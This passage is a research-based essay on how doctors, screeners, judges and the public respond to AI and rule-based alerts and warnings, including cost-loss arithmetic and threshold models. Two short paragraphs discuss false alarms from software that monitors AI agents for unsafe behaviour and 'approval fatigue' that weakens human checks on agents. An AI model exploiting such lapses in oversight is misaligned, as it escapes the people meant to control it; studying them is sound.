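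The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. If the AI also gives 30% because of the same shadow, the radiologist has learned little. But 30% is well above 10%, so a radiologist who forgets the overlap will take the AI's figure as a reason to raise the estimate. When the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' estimates rose on average, while Bayes' rule would have lowered them. Their accuracy fell in these uncertain cases and improved when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong.

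The amount of underweighting depends on how the model treats this overlap. If it assumes that radiologists fully allow for the overlap, the estimated weight on the AI's evidence is 0.53, close to the 0.51 that Kovach and colleagues found among members of the public judging ages from photographs. That model fits the radiologists' answers much worse, and under it the overseer in the example would still be at only about 4%.

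Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with radiologists is the best evidence that professionals give a machine too little weight, but it doesn't show why. They leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. The experiment also didn't vary whether the radiologists had seen the AI make mistakes, so it can't show that visible errors caused the underweighting.

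Results varied widely around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI's help. Martin (2026) analysed the same radiologists in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and found that, among those of similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. People who know how often they are wrong seem better able to decide when to listen to an AI.

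### Two years with a clot detector

The radiologists in that experiment were assessing old cases, whereas *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system as they interpreted 117,063 scans of patients with suspected blood clots in the lungs. The hospitals introduced an AI detector at different sites between 2019 and 2022. When it detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed a bright orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area.

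In a study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists agreed with 84% of the detector's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings in the first year but 12% by the second, and the rate then levelled off. If seeing a machine err made professionals steadily less willing to rely on it, rejections should have become more common. The researchers can't tell whether the radiologists learned that the detector was good or became more deferential.

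Even the early rejections may have been reasonable. A meta-analysis the researchers cite found that detectors of this type catch 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. If 15 of every 100 patients scanned have a clot, such a detector would flag about 13 of them, along with about 12 patients who have no clot. An ideal reader would then reject nearly half of its alerts, and by that standard the radiologists accepted too many. If the hospital's detector was more accurate than average, they may have accepted about the right number. A rejection rate alone can't show whether radiologists discounted the alerts, because it doesn't reveal how many alerts were false.

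Follow-up scans don't settle who was right. Only 3.8% of the patients scanned with the AI had another scan within 30 days, and treatment may have dissolved some clots in the meantime.

### What an override means

Hospital software also warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them of tests and vaccinations. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules and don't state a probability. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them in the studies covered by a review that Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

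Ancker and colleagues examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Overall, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

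These figures look like a cry-wolf effect, but the study didn't measure how many alerts were false. The researchers used repetition as a rough sign that an alert was uninformative. A doctor who has a good reason to override an alert probably still has that reason when the alert repeats, and after overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats. The study also compared clinicians with one another, and their patients differed.

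The researchers also looked for a decline over time. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a fall, probably because patients seen late in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere. In an earlier study, however, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

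Professionals often override an alert without rejecting its warning. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode 59.6% of the alerts, and the most common reasons they chose were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These doctors may have believed the alert and wanted to check before prescribing.

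Some overrides also draw on information that the alert does not use. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might make common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, riskier. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of them each year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend. Acceptance varied much more with whether the patient had taken such a drug before than with the year.

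| Patient's history | Alerts accepted | Alerts overridden | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had taken such a drug | 567 | 845 | 40% |
| Had not | 912 | 37 | 96% |

If a patient has already taken a painkiller without trouble, that is some evidence that the drug is safe for them, though it may not be enough to justify every override. The clinicians clearly did not ignore the alerts indiscriminately. They also accepted a larger share of alerts for patients whose genes put them at greater risk (70%, against 61%).

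### Sepsis alerts, counted by patient and by alarm

Hospitals use AI to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so sepsis alerts are a closer match to the 15% alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes one such system, TREWS, at five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, DC. In two years, TREWS raised alerts on 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours.

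They did this even though only about a quarter of the alerts were for patients whom researchers later identified as having sepsis. Similarly, Manzey and colleagues found in the laboratory that people keep checking unreliable alarms when checking is easy. Entering an evaluation didn't commit clinicians to anything, since they could record that the patient didn't have sepsis.

The clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so they did not simply accept the system's suggestions either. They confirmed it for 71% of patients who had sepsis by the later definition and, by subtraction, about 25% of the others. Some of the dismissals among the remaining 29% of true cases were harmful, though some of these patients may not have looked ill yet. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true case in the evening or at night, and when the patient lacked the usual symptoms. An early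 warning is most valuable when those symptoms are absent, but that is also when clinicians are least able to confirm it themselves.

Staff have had better reasons to doubt other sepsis systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examines the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use. The study covered 227,091 hospital stays and found that the model burdened staff with many alerts, few of which were correct.

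The share of the sepsis model's positive predictions that are correct depends on how researchers count them. The model repeatedly updates its prediction for each patient, and researchers usually judge it by the highest prediction before sepsis begins. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared this method with counting every prediction separately, using 31,951 hospital stays. They found that 14.5% of positive predictions were correct when counted by patient, but only 4% when every prediction was counted.

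A hospital could therefore truthfully tell its staff that about 15% of flagged patients develop sepsis, while a nurse who responds to every alarm finds that only about 4% are correct. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, it would be worthwhile to act once per flagged patient but not on every alarm. Someone who knew only the 15% figure might wrongly accuse a nurse who stopped responding of discounting the warnings.

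*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews in which clinicians said they rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative. Of the 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors reviewed in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 found mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led some staff to ignore alarms and others to disable them.

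An alert system can catch more cases without raising more false alarms. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that a newer sepsis system had produced a tenth as many false alerts while identifying 46% more cases. This is the hospital's own account, and fewer false alerts don't by themselves show that staff respond more often.

Staff seem to respond to sepsis alerts enough to affect patients' survival. Across 18 studies in emergency departments, introducing an alert system was associated with a 19% lower risk of death, according to *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*. Hospitals that introduce alerts may also improve their sepsis care in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

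### Child-welfare screeners, judges and hurricane forecasters

Hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores they saw wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the tool had changed the screeners' decisions, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

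The screeners could resist the faulty scores without knowing about the fault because they had other information about each family. Their behaviour is evidence against blind obedience, and it shows that people can reject bad scores without rejecting the whole system.

In many US courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will misbehave if released before trial, and the judge deciding on bail may override its recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges it studied were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, with most of them doing no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked and reacted less to dramatic events.

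For most of these judges, overriding the algorithm was a mistake, which is stronger evidence that they discounted its advice than a high override rate would be. But the overrides include both releasing people the algorithm rated risky and detaining people it rated safe, and only the releases resemble ignoring an alert. The study also can't show that the judges would have followed a colleague's recommendation more closely.

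Hurricane forecasting seems to offer a simpler comparison because everyone can later see where a storm went. If an AI model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts did over a season, that might mean the forecasters should have trusted it more.

An AI can beat the official forecast even if forecasters didn't discount it, because they combine several sources. Suppose the AI's predicted position is 70 miles off and the other guidance is 130 miles off in the same direction. A forecaster who gives them equal weight will be 100 miles off, so the AI's error will be 30% smaller than the official forecast's. Nobody knows before a season which source will do best, and one season contains few storms. To test for discounting, researchers would need the forecasters' predictions before and after they saw the AI's, along with the record available to them at the time.

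### Ignoring everything and approving everything

A professional who stops responding to alerts may distrust them, believing they are probably wrong, or may have stopped paying attention because of fatigue. Fatigue can affect even someone who still believes the alerts are good. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described distrust without fatigue: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

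Timing can help separate learned distrust from overload. If doctors had learned to distrust a reminder, they should have responded to it less over the months, but Ancker and colleagues mostly found no such decline. They found that clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted fewer, which looks more like overload. After a day with many alerts, clinicians using TREWS were also less likely to evaluate an alert promptly.

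Radiologists who hovered their cursor over about a quarter of the clot detector's alerts agreed with 91% of its positive findings. Those who hovered over only 8% and those who hovered over 45% both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who hovered least agreed less often because they bypassed the alerts, while those who hovered most did so because they examined the alerts closely and found more to dispute. Showing radiologists the detector's track record might persuade those who examine the alerts but would do little for those who don't look at them.

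Security analysts, who watch computer networks for attacks, face far more alerts than most doctors. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Analysts cope with the volume by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming for those marked severe, or relying too heavily on the software's severity scores.

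Ignoring such alerts may not be sensible, even though each one is very unlikely to signal a real attack. The average data breach costs $4.88 million, according to a figure quoted in the survey. If every missed attack cost that much, it would be worth spending up to $488 to check an alert with even a one-in-10,000 chance of being real. The true figure must be lower because many attacks do little damage, but the main obstacle may be that analysts don't have time for thousands of checks a day.

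People who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code or moving files with little help, may also face many false alarms. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, tested software that monitors agents for unsafe behaviour. Between 39% and 58% of its alarms were false, depending on the monitor and the set of tasks. They used a benchmark and did not measure how human reviewers would respond. If agents misbehave less often in ordinary use, a larger share of the alarms there will be false.

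Many agents also ask for the user's approval before they act. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. They draw partly on research with experienced software developers, who trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. They argue from earlier work, so the paper doesn't establish how often users approve something harmful.

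An override rate of nearly 100% is poor evidence that doctors distrust drug warnings, because a tired doctor may dismiss a warning just to get the prescription through. An approval rate of nearly 100% is also poor evidence that people trust AI agents, since a tired programmer may approve an agent's request just to keep working. In both cases, the person lets a possible danger pass by choosing the quickest way to get on with the job.

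### Who pays for a false alarm

Professionals may also respond badly to alerts they believe, because their personal costs differ from the total costs. Suppose again that a precaution costs 1 and a harm costs 10. If the overseer bears the full cost of the precaution but only a fifth of the harm, their personal cost-loss ratio is 1/2 instead of 1/10. They will ignore an alert that puts the chance of harm at 15%, even if they fully accept that estimate.

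Accountability can also push people the other way. If ignoring an alert before a disaster would end the overseer's career, they might count the loss as 50, which makes their personal threshold 2%. They will then take precautions at 3%, even though the actual expected loss is too small to justify them. Neither overseer is mistaken about the machine, and a better track record wouldn't change what they do.

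*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often three levels of alert stopped a prescription at one hospital, and the results suggest how much enforcement matters.

| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 97% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1% |

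The hospital didn't assign the levels at random, and it used reminders for some problems it considered less serious, so doctors may have ignored reminders partly because less was at stake. Still, a reminder that changes one prescription in a hundred achieves little, even if it is accurate.

How hard it is to act on a warning may also help explain why emergency doctors accepted 96% of the gene-based painkiller warnings and rheumatologists only 43%. An emergency doctor can often choose another drug for a patient they have just met, while a rheumatologist may have to replace a treatment that has worked for years.

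Other evidence suggests that incentives have limits. Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists payments for accuracy, but the payments didn't significantly change how the AI affected them. The researchers also considered whether fear of lawsuits made radiologists unwilling to rule out a disease. This fear can't fully explain their behavior, because they lowered their estimates of the chance of disease when the AI was confident that a patient was healthy.

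Organisations can distort responses to alerts further by judging each decision by its outcome. An overseer who ignores an alert showing a calibrated 5% risk of harm, when the threshold for acting is 10%, has decided correctly, but one such decision in 20 will end in harm. Staff will learn to act on too many alerts if their hospital investigates only the ignored ones that end in harm, and on too few if it counts only false alarms.

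## What ignoring calibrated alerts costs

An overseer who ignores some of a calibrated system's alerts may lose very little or a great deal, depending on the stakes. Suppose an alert gives a probability p of harm, a precaution costs C, the harm would cost L, and the overseer takes the precaution with probability q. The expected cost is then

qC + (1 − q)pL.

The first term is the cost of the precautions that the overseer takes, and the second is the harm that follows when they take none. An overseer who always complied would pay C, so imperfect compliance adds

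(1 − q)(pL − C).

In the example of 10,000 cases, the system sends 500 alerts with an average probability of 15%, and a precaution costs 1. The table shows the total cost of the alerted cases for two sizes of harm.

| Overseer's response | Total cost if L = 10 | Total cost if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Heeds every alert | 500 | 500 |
| Heeds half, at random | 625 | 4,000 |
| Heeds none | 750 | 7,500 |

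Heeding only half the alerts forfeits 125 of the 250 units they could save when L is 10, and 3,500 of 7,000 when L is 100. The forfeited savings grow 28-fold when the harm grows tenfold because the burden of taking precautions stays the same.

These figures apply only if the precaution always works. If it prevented only half the harms, the alerts could save only 3,250 when L is 100, and heeding only half of them would lose half of that saving.

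The figures are also based on an overseer who ignores alerts at random, whereas a good doctor ignores the ones that look least worrying. Suppose the ignored half contains only 15 of the 75 harms. When L is 10, the overseer's total loss is 400, which is less than the loss from heeding every alert. When L is 100, the total loss is 1,750, and heeding every alert would have been much better.

### Warning less often

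If people ignore a source that warns too often, its designers might prevent more harm by warning less. Roulston and Smith built a model to find the best warning threshold, the lowest probability at which the source issues a warning. In the model's simplest version, compliance equals the threshold. People respond to 10% of warnings from a source that warns at 10% or above, and to 60% of warnings from one that warns only at 60% or above. This version assumes that the forecasts are calibrated and that every probability from 0 to 1 comes up equally often.

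If precautions have almost no downside, the best threshold is the one that prevents the most harm. With a threshold of t, warnings precede a share 1 − t² of the harms and people respond to a share t of the warnings, so they prevent t(1 − t²) of the harms.

| Warning threshold | Harms preceded by a warning | Warnings heeded | Harms prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 91% | 30% | 27% |
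| 58% | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%. Raising a low threshold leaves few additional harms without a warning, because the warnings it removes were unlikely to come true, and it makes people more responsive to the rest. When the cost-loss ratio is 0.1, as in the costed fable, the model's best threshold is about 59%, nearly six times the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile. Roulston and Smith noticed that Britain's Met Office was using a similar threshold, 60%, for early warnings of severe weather, which would look much too high if everyone heeded them.

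At a 10% threshold, only 45% of warnings are false, yet the villagers in this model answer just one in ten. Most students in Bliss's alarm experiment answered a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that were true. If the villagers did the same, the best threshold would be about 33%, which would prevent 59% of the harms, compared with 54% at a 10% threshold. The case for warning less often is therefore much weaker if people tolerate false alarms as well as those students did.

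Roulston and Smith allow for different degrees of tolerance by adding an exponent, λ, to the rule for compliance:

q = t^λ.

People heed every warning if λ is 0. At a threshold of 15%, they heed 68% of warnings if λ is 0.2, 15% if it is 1, and about 0.3% if it is 3. Raising the threshold to 60% increases those shares to 90%, 60% and 22%.

Raising the threshold helps most when people are mildly intolerant, precautions cost little relative to the potential loss, and confident forecasts are common. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and λ at about 0.2, raising the threshold from 1% to the optimum of around 30% cuts the average cost by more than half. The largest possible cut is about 30% when the ratio is 0.1, and it is very small when the ratio is 0.5. Raising the threshold helps less if λ is much lower, because people already respond well, or much higher, because they ignore nearly every forecast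 short of certainty.

A higher threshold helps much less when harms are rare. Roulston and Smith also ran the model with a distribution in which high probabilities seldom come up. If the average forecast under that distribution is 10%, fewer than 2% of harms follow a forecast of 60% or more, compared with 64% when all probabilities are equally common. A source that waited for 60% would miss almost every harm, so better responses to its few warnings would make little difference. When confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, choosing the best threshold reduced the average cost by less than 5%. In the example of 10,000 cases, where the alerts cluster around 15%, a 60% threshold would eliminate virtually all of them.

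Roulston and Smith chose their compliance rule for convenience and say the true relationship is poorly understood. That relationship may also change from month to month with recent false alarms, or depend on what the neighbours do. LeClerc tested the idea on students in a salting experiment and found no clear benefit from raising the threshold from 20% to 30%.

### Keeping quiet about a 40% risk

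One objection to a higher threshold is that it withholds true information. A forecaster who warns only at 58% or above doesn't mention a 40% risk, even to people who would have taken a precaution. Silence also becomes less reassuring. If all probabilities are equally common, the average risk in cases without a warning is 5% with a 10% threshold but 29% with a 58% threshold. An overseer who still treats silence as a sign of safety could badly underestimate the risk.

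Roulston and Smith reply that forecasters can avoid the choice by stating probabilities, because they then don't have to guess how many false alarms each listener will tolerate.

Bolton and Katok (2018) tested this reply with 240 students in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*. In each of 100 rounds, a student could buy a precaution at a fixed price or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss averaged 50%. Some students saw the chance for that round, while others saw only advice on whether to buy the precaution. In one version, the precaution cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. In those rounds, students bought it 88% of the time if they saw the probability and 62% if they saw only the advice.

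False alarms made students in both groups less likely to act on later warnings, but this cry-wolf effect was smaller for those who saw a probability than for those who saw only advice. The result may not extend to a 15% alert. The warnings in this version all concerned losses that were more likely than not, and seeing a percentage made LeClerc's students less likely to salt when the risk was low.

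A hospital can show a risk estimate beside every patient's name without choosing a cutoff, but if it wants the software to interrupt nurses, someone has to decide which risks justify an interruption.

### Tornado deaths and the false alarm ratio

The best-known attempt to measure the harm from false alarms concerns tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used the fact that false alarms are more common in some parts of the United States than in others. They ran a regression on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to estimate how casualties vary with the local false alarm ratio when other measured factors stay the same.

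Tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between places. The estimates vary with the size of the area and the length of the period used to measure the ratio. Simmons and Sutter also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4–11%.

This is what one would expect if false alarms teach people not to take shelter, but places with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for other reasons, such as weaker houses, more tornadoes at night, or hills that hide an approaching storm. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found that forecasters detect fewer tornadoes and raise more false alarms where radar coverage is poorer. People in such places might die because they got no warning, or a late one, rather than because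 they ignored one.

Cho and Kurdzo's regression deals with some of these problems by controlling for the tornado's strength, the number of people in its path, the share living in mobile homes, and whether a warning was in force. Across tornadoes from 1998 to 2017, a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher was still associated with about 6% more casualties, with a margin of error from roughly 3% to 9%. The estimate was almost the same for tornadoes from October 2007 onwards, none of which were in the original study.

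This is good evidence that the pattern is real, but weaker evidence that ignored warnings cause it. Cho and Kurdzo left out the season and the time of day, which earlier work had linked to casualties. They also appear to have averaged each area's false-alarm ratio over a whole period, which would include some false alarms that came after a tornado and so could not have led people to ignore its warning.

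Surveys conflict on whether people in these areas ignore warnings. Trainor and colleagues' results suggest that they do, but in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. If anything, people who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves.

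Even if false alarms do lead to deaths, warnings appear to prevent many more. In Cho and Kurdzo's model, a warning reduces a tornado's casualties by 55%. Taken at face value, their estimates imply that a tornado would hurt about a third fewer people with a warning in an area where 72% of warnings are false than without one in an area that had never had a false alarm.

American forecasters have tried issuing fewer tornado warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that they had raised their threshold for warning, although their skill had not changed. IDA's *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025), a review by a US research organisation, found that the National Weather Service had met its goal for reducing false alarms in nine of the previous 12 years, but had consistently missed its goals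 for detecting tornadoes and giving people enough notice. Simmons and Sutter estimated that fewer false alarms and longer notice had about equal benefits, which suggests that trading one for the other saves no lives on balance. IDA could not say whether the change had worked, because the weather service's parent agency does not track its progress by deaths or economic damage.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

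In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) tracked the movements of 17 million mobile devices around more than 3,000 air-raid alerts in Ukraine between March and September 2022, and also examined who was hurt. In the first months, people moved quickly when an alert came, but by the summer they moved much less.

The researchers estimated how much casualties fell when people moved more, and used this to calculate that the response to alerts had prevented 1,269 to 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35–45% of the number in their main data. If people had kept responding as they did at first, a further 8–15% of the casualties in the later months would not have happened.

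False alarms don't seem to explain the decline. The response faded just as much in places where a larger share of recent alerts had preceded an actual attack. It faded most where people had spent the most time under alert, which Van Dijcke and colleagues interpret as fatigue. They found little sign that people had switched to sheltering underground or indoors.

The estimate of avoidable casualties depends on the link between movement and safety staying the same as it was early in the war. It also leaves out the sleep and work people lose when they spend hours in a basement every night. Part of the decline may therefore reflect a reasonable decision to accept more risk.

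### Overridden drug alerts

*The national cost of adverse drug events* (2018) used medication orders for 40,990 patients at one Boston hospital to estimate the cost of ignored alerts for all adult inpatients in the United States. It estimated that software raised 78.8 million medication alerts in 2014 and that clinicians wrongly overrode 5.5 million of them, leading to about 196,600 injuries to patients that cost between $871 million and $1.8 billion to treat.

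These totals imply that about one in 28 wrong overrides led to an injury and that each injury cost at least $4,400 to treat. The average wrong override therefore cost about $160 or more, so heeding the alert would have been worthwhile whenever changing the prescription cost less. The estimate leaves out lawsuits and patients' suffering. It also assumes that one hospital's results hold nationally and that a different prescription would have prevented the injury.

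Only about 7% of the alerts were wrongly overridden, but a hospital can't judge its losses from its override rate. The systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* describes a study by Wong and colleagues in which reviewers judged whether overrides were appropriate. Injuries that the drug had at least possibly caused followed 2.7 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate ones.

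| Type of alert | Injuries per 100 appropriate overrides | Injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Risk to older patients | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 0 | 30.8 |

Some patients will still be injured when doctors override alerts appropriately. If the inappropriate overrides involved sicker patients, the difference between the two columns overstates the benefit of compliance. Most drug alerts also state no probability, so these studies measure the harm from ignoring justified warnings in general, which may differ from the harm from ignoring calibrated ones.

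### Heeding too much

Heeding warnings can also be a large burden, even when each precaution is small. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion. The warnings covered whole counties, so most people who received them were a safe distance from the storm.

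Cho and Kurdzo value a life at $10.8 million in 2018 dollars. At roughly that value, warnings would have to prevent about 250 deaths a year, or a larger number of injuries, to justify sheltering for all of those hours. Tornadoes killed or injured about 780 people a year in Cho and Kurdzo's data, so it is far from clear that everybody should have sheltered every time. In 2007 the weather service began warning smaller areas around each storm. By the study's estimate, this would save 66 million hours of actual sheltering a year, worth $750 million, after allowing for the many people who ignore warnings.

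Sometimes a person who never saw the alert pays for the mistake. A patient may take antibiotics for an infection that they don't have, or a family may face an investigation over abuse that never happened. Suppose that acting on a false alarm does harm D to the person it concerns. Acting is then worthwhile only when

pL > C + (1 − p)D.

For a 15% alert with C at 1 and L at 10, heeding the alert is justified only if D is below about 0.6. Heeding it is therefore a mistake if a wrongly flagged person suffers at least as much as the precaution costs the overseer. When L is 100, D can be as high as 16. High stakes thus justify some harm to innocent people, but an overseer who counts only their own costs will act too often.

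All of this assumes that the alerts are calibrated. If harm follows only 3% of the alerts that put the risk at 15%, an overseer who obeys them all loses 350 when L is 10, as in the earlier example of blind trust. But when L is 100, the same 500 precautions prevent 15 harms worth 1,500, for a net saving of 1,000. Alerts that overstate a danger fivefold can therefore still be worth heeding, if the true risk is above the cost-loss ratio and the precaution does little harm to others.

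Some alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that should remind hospital doctors to check a new patient's medicines but goes off when someone in an outpatient clinic opens the record. Another prompts nurses to arrange a suicide assessment if depression appears on the patient's list of past and present problems, whatever the reason for admission. Following such alerts wastes time, but ignoring them can become a habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians with this habit may overlook true alerts.

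A little distrust may also encourage developers to fix bad alerts. *Cry‐wolf syndrome in recommendation* (Li, Li and Liang, 2023) uses a mathematical model of a manufacturer that pays less attention to a forecaster after advice that turned out badly. This reaction always leaves the manufacturer worse off if the forecaster's skill is fixed. But if the forecaster can improve, the prospect of losing influence can motivate it to do so. Developers of a hospital's warning system might respond to the same pressure, though it can't help where the alerts are already as accurate as the evidence allows.

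## Presentation and track-record designs that have been tested

Designers can influence how overseers respond to a system's alerts even when the alerts are as accurate as the evidence allows. Experiments have tested letting people adjust forecasts, grading alarms by likelihood and disclosing accuracy figures. Some measured only whether people used the system more. That isn't enough to evaluate alerts, because a design that makes people follow a good system more closely may also make them follow a bad one more closely.

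### Room to adjust

The best-known remedy for algorithm aversion is to let people change the algorithm's answer a little. In the first experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 people forecast the percentile scores of 20 high school students on a maths test. Before starting, everyone learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and most then had to choose between using the model and relying only on themselves.

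When people could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose to use it, compared with 32% when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. People who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, found that the size of the adjustment people were allowed to make to the model's forecasts hardly mattered. When they could make no adjustment, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust forecasts by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles respectively. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5 on average.

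These people chose before they had seen the model err. In a third experiment, participants made ten forecasts, learned their average error and then picked a method for ten more. More than 80% of every group chose to use the model in some form. Those who chose to adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were then off by 17.9 on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts therefore still worked after feedback, though a single average is less vivid than a run of false alarms.

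The main result has held up on another task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to forecast hourly bike rentals. When people could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes, 74% chose it, compared with 51% when they couldn't, and the average error was 110 bikes instead of 128. Half of the participants also saw graphs of how the model used temperature, time of day and other factors. The graphs made little difference, with 64% of those who saw them choosing the model, compared with 60% of the rest. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the graphs, but it gives designers no reason to expect a large one.

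Being able to adjust forecasts seems to make people more willing to use them in general, not just when they come from an algorithm. In a further experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, it raised the share of people who chose the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), people were 7 percentage points more likely to prefer an algorithm to an equally accurate person when they could adjust the recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, so adjustment failed as a safeguard and decisions got worse.

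### Adjusting a safety alert

Suppose an overseer may adjust the probability in each AI alert by up to two percentage points. If the harm would be ten times as bad as taking the precaution, the overseer should take the precaution whenever the probability of harm is above 10%. The overseer can lower a 15% alert only to 13%, which still justifies the precaution. With a ten-point limit, the overseer could lower it to 5%, which does not. People seem to like a small limit about as much as a large one, so there is little reason to offer the larger.

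A small allowance can reverse a decision only near the threshold, where the average loss from a mistake is small. Wrongly ignoring a 12% alert loses 0.2 on average, because the expected harm is 1.2 and the precaution costs 1. But if the harm would be 1,000, a 2% alert carries an expected harm of 20, and a two-point allowance would let the overseer reduce the alert to zero. For alerts like that, it would make more sense to limit the change to a proportion of the stated probability, though the experiments didn't test such a limit.

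A tight limit also prevents overseers from using what they know and the system doesn't. If a nurse can see that a patient is grey and confused, an adjustment of two points is far too small. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important information of their own. A hospital could keep the limit for ordinary second thoughts and lift it when the nurse records a new fact.

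Unlike the participants, overseers don't commit to a whole batch of forecasts. The closest equivalent on a ward would be a team agreeing in advance to act on every alert still above the threshold after adjustment.

### More use, or better use?

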